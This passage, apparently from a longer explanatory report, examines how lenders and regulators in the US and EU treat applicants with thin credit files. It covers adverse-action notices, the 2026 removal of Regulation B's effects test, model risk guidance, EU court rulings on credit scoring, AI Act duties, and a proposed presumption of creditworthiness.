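| Number of accounts | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Recent inquiries | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Late payments | 95 | 90 | None |

The notice would list length of history first and number of accounts second. The shortfalls would be the same whether the prediction was reliable or close to a guess. A lender also can't add "we were unsure" as a reason if its model doesn't score uncertainty, because the reasons must be factors the system scored.

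A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four factors that lowered it (five if recent inquiries are one of them). The sample notices have blanks for the score, its date and the range of possible scores, but none for a margin of error.

Regulation B lets a lender say that it can't judge an application only if it lacks enough data for a decision and the applicant could supply what is missing. The lender may then refuse the application as incomplete or send a notice listing what it needs and by when. The notice is far more useful than a refusal to someone with a thin file and years of bank statements. But if the lender has enough data to decide, it can't give missing information as the reason. A model that turns one seven-month-old account into a three-digit score makes it easy to treat the data as sufficient,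 so an overconfident score could deprive the applicant of the chance to send more.

When an application falls into what the CFPB calls a "gray band", where the score alone leads to neither approval nor refusal, and a reviewer then refuses it, the notice must give reasons from both the score and the review. The applicant might then learn that the lender couldn't verify their income, which they can fix sooner than a short credit history.

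### Claims based on unequal effects

Until July 2026, Regulation B also contained an "effects test" for what lawyers call disparate impact. A policy that fell more heavily on a protected group could be unlawful, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless the policy served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less unequal way. The test gave lenders a legal reason to look for better ways of judging thin files.

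A lender that refused everyone with fewer than three accounts might have failed the first part of the test, because minority applicants in Blattner and Nelson's data were more likely than others to have files that thin. The lender would then have had to defend the policy against alternatives such as checking bank records.

In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing the test, arguing that ECOA does not support such claims. It received about 64,500 comments, mostly opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), appeared on April 22, 2026 and took effect on July 21.

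The CFPB argues that ECOA's text lacks the effects language found in other civil rights statutes, and that the Federal Reserve Board relied on legislative history when it first wrote the effects test into Regulation B. Opponents reply that the statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, which they say is effects-based language that the Supreme Court has used before. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes both positions.

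Four organizations sued on May 27 (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). One of them, SolasAI, sells software that tests models for discrimination, so it has a commercial interest in the old rule as well as a legal argument. A later article by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the new rule during the case and that written arguments are due to continue until January 12, 2027. The new rule was therefore in force in December 2026, and an appeal is likely whoever wins.

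Deliberate discrimination remains illegal under ECOA. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 allows claims based on unequal effects, and some state laws go further than federal ones. For credit cards and car loans, though, a US lender now has much less federal legal pressure to check whether its treatment of thin files is necessary. UK equality law still covers indirect discrimination, which is the basis of the argument for showing reviewers a warning.

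### Bank guidance on unreliable models

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, on April 17, 2026, though many descriptions of US banking rules still cite the older version. The Federal Reserve acted jointly with the two other main federal bank regulators. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

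The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that they understand a model's limitations, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and consider recalibrating or rebuilding it when the two diverge. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for not following these recommendations, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

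A bank could follow the guidance without ever looking at thin files separately, since it doesn't specify which groups of borrowers to check. The 2011 version described understanding a model's uncertainty as an important goal, and mentioned the confidence interval around an estimate as one way to measure it. The 2026 version has no equivalent passage. Even the older advice would have helped only partly, because a confidence interval normally reflects a shortage of training examples, not of facts about the applicant.

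Banks also buy most of their credit scores from outside companies. The guidance notes that a vendor might not share its code, data or methods, but recommends that banks still learn about the model's development data and performance. A large bank could cite this recommendation when asking FICO or VantageScore for accuracy and default rates by the number of accounts in a borrower's file.

### Two European rulings on credit scores

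The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a fully automated decision that seriously affects someone only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human review, give their side and contest the result.

This left a gap when one company produced the score and another used it. In a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied information.

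The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, the applicant couldn't get an explanation from either company, because the lender usually doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score. The ruling matters most where a low score almost always leads to refusal. If a lender also gives real weight to bank records or an interview, the ruling may not apply to the bureau.

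The Court also said that any national law authorizing such scoring must include safeguards, among them suitable statistical methods and measures to keep the risk of error low. This could support an argument that a bureau should know how often it misjudges people with thin files. But the Court did not say how accurate an individual score must be, or that a bureau must withhold a score based on very little data.

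The second ruling, from February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used their data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

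For a thin file, such an explanation might read, "With three years of history instead of seven months, your estimated risk would have been 6% instead of 10%." This is much more informative than "limited credit experience", but it still presents 10% as a fact about the applicant, whose own risk might be 2% or 18%.

A newer EU directive on consumer credit, due to apply from November 20, 2026, may do more for people with thin files. It requires lenders to assess applicants using information about their income and expenses, which a credit file often lacks, and it gives applicants a right to human review of automated assessments.

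### The AI Act's duties for credit scoring

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, unless they are used to detect fraud. The duties for these systems were to begin on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

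Several of the duties bear on thin files.

| Duty | What it could mean for thin files |
|---|---|
| Training data must be sufficiently representative (Article 10) | The developer looks for kinds of applicant missing from past loans |
| Instructions must state the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups (Article 13) | The lender learns that the model ranks people with one or two accounts less accurately |
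| People overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits and override it (Article 14) | A reviewer can set aside a score based on almost no data |
| Accuracy must be appropriate to the system's purpose (Article 15) | The Act sets no minimum, for thin files or any others |

Article 13 comes closer than anything else in these laws to requiring the thin-file test that researchers have not published. But it has the developer inform the lender, not the applicant, and the developer could argue that people with thin files are not a group it needs to report on. Article 10 addresses a shortage of training examples better than a shortage of facts about each applicant.

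The duties may also take years to apply to many lenders. A system already in use before December 2, 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. This gives lenders some reason to keep an old model, even if a new one would work better on thin files.

### A presumption of creditworthiness

Under all these rules, applicants have to show that they are a good risk. *Presumption of Creditworthiness*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, proposes reversing that burden for people without scores. It argues that past borrowing may be a fair basis for judging people who have a credit history, but that having no history is different from having a bad one. The article points out that some newcomers already get the benefit of the doubt because they attend college, can put down a deposit, or have a relative who adds them to a credit card.

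The article proposes three changes:

1. Lenders would set up programs that give people without scores their first loan on terms like those for borrowers with "very good" or "excellent" credit.
2. Alternatively, legislators would forbid lenders to refuse people because they have no score.
3. New laws would stop employers, landlords and insurers from using credit scores.

The first change would use "special purpose credit programs", an exemption in ECOA for lending to disadvantaged groups. The CFPB's 2026 rule also restricts these programs. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* says the rule practically ends them at for-profit lenders. But a program open to everyone without a score, whatever their race or sex, probably doesn't need the exemption. The greater obstacle is that lenders have to expect to make money on such a program.

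The article supports its argument with examples from other countries. Lenders in the Netherlands and Spain mainly check for past missed payments, so an empty record counts as a clean one. Lenders in France and Japan rely more on income and the applicant's relationship with the bank. The article notes that several of these countries have lower default rates than the United States on some kinds of loan, such as mortgages, but accepts that differences in welfare systems and attitudes to debt limit the comparison. It also says that Germany's SCHUFA could give people with no payment history a score, typically in the 90% range, though this score is as exact a percentage as one based on a full record.

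The strongest objection is that a presumption doesn't tell the lender who will repay. Suppose the 1,000 applicants with nearly empty files all get a loan priced for people with a 2% risk, on which the lender earns $20 if the borrower repays and loses $600 if they default. At the pool's actual risk of 10%, the average result is

0.90 × 20 − 0.10 × 600 = −$42

or a loss of $42,000 in all. Someone has to cover it, whether the lender, taxpayers or other borrowers.

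The article argues in response that harsh terms themselves cause defaults, so better terms would make these borrowers safer. That is plausible, but on this loan the default rate would have to fall from 10% to 3.2% for the lender to break even. It also estimates that about 16 million people without scores may be at least "fair" risks, and that many of them would become profitable long-term customers. But "fair" begins at 580 on FICO's scale and "very good" begins at 740, so the proposal would offer many people much better terms than the evidence about them supports.

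Some people without scores have never borrowed, while others have records that went stale after they defaulted. FICO expects most of the second group to score poorly, so a presumption that covered them would ignore evidence the lender already has. The Dutch and Spanish approach avoids this by excluding people with recent missed payments.

A narrower law looks more workable. It would require lenders to offer a small first loan on good terms to anyone without a recent default on record. If the loans in the example were a tenth of the size, the lender would lose $4,200 instead of $42,000 and would learn something from each one. The trial loan described earlier is similar but voluntary.

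Even then, the presumption would protect people only until they had a score. A lender forbidden to refuse someone for having no score could still refuse them a few months later for a low score based on a single account.
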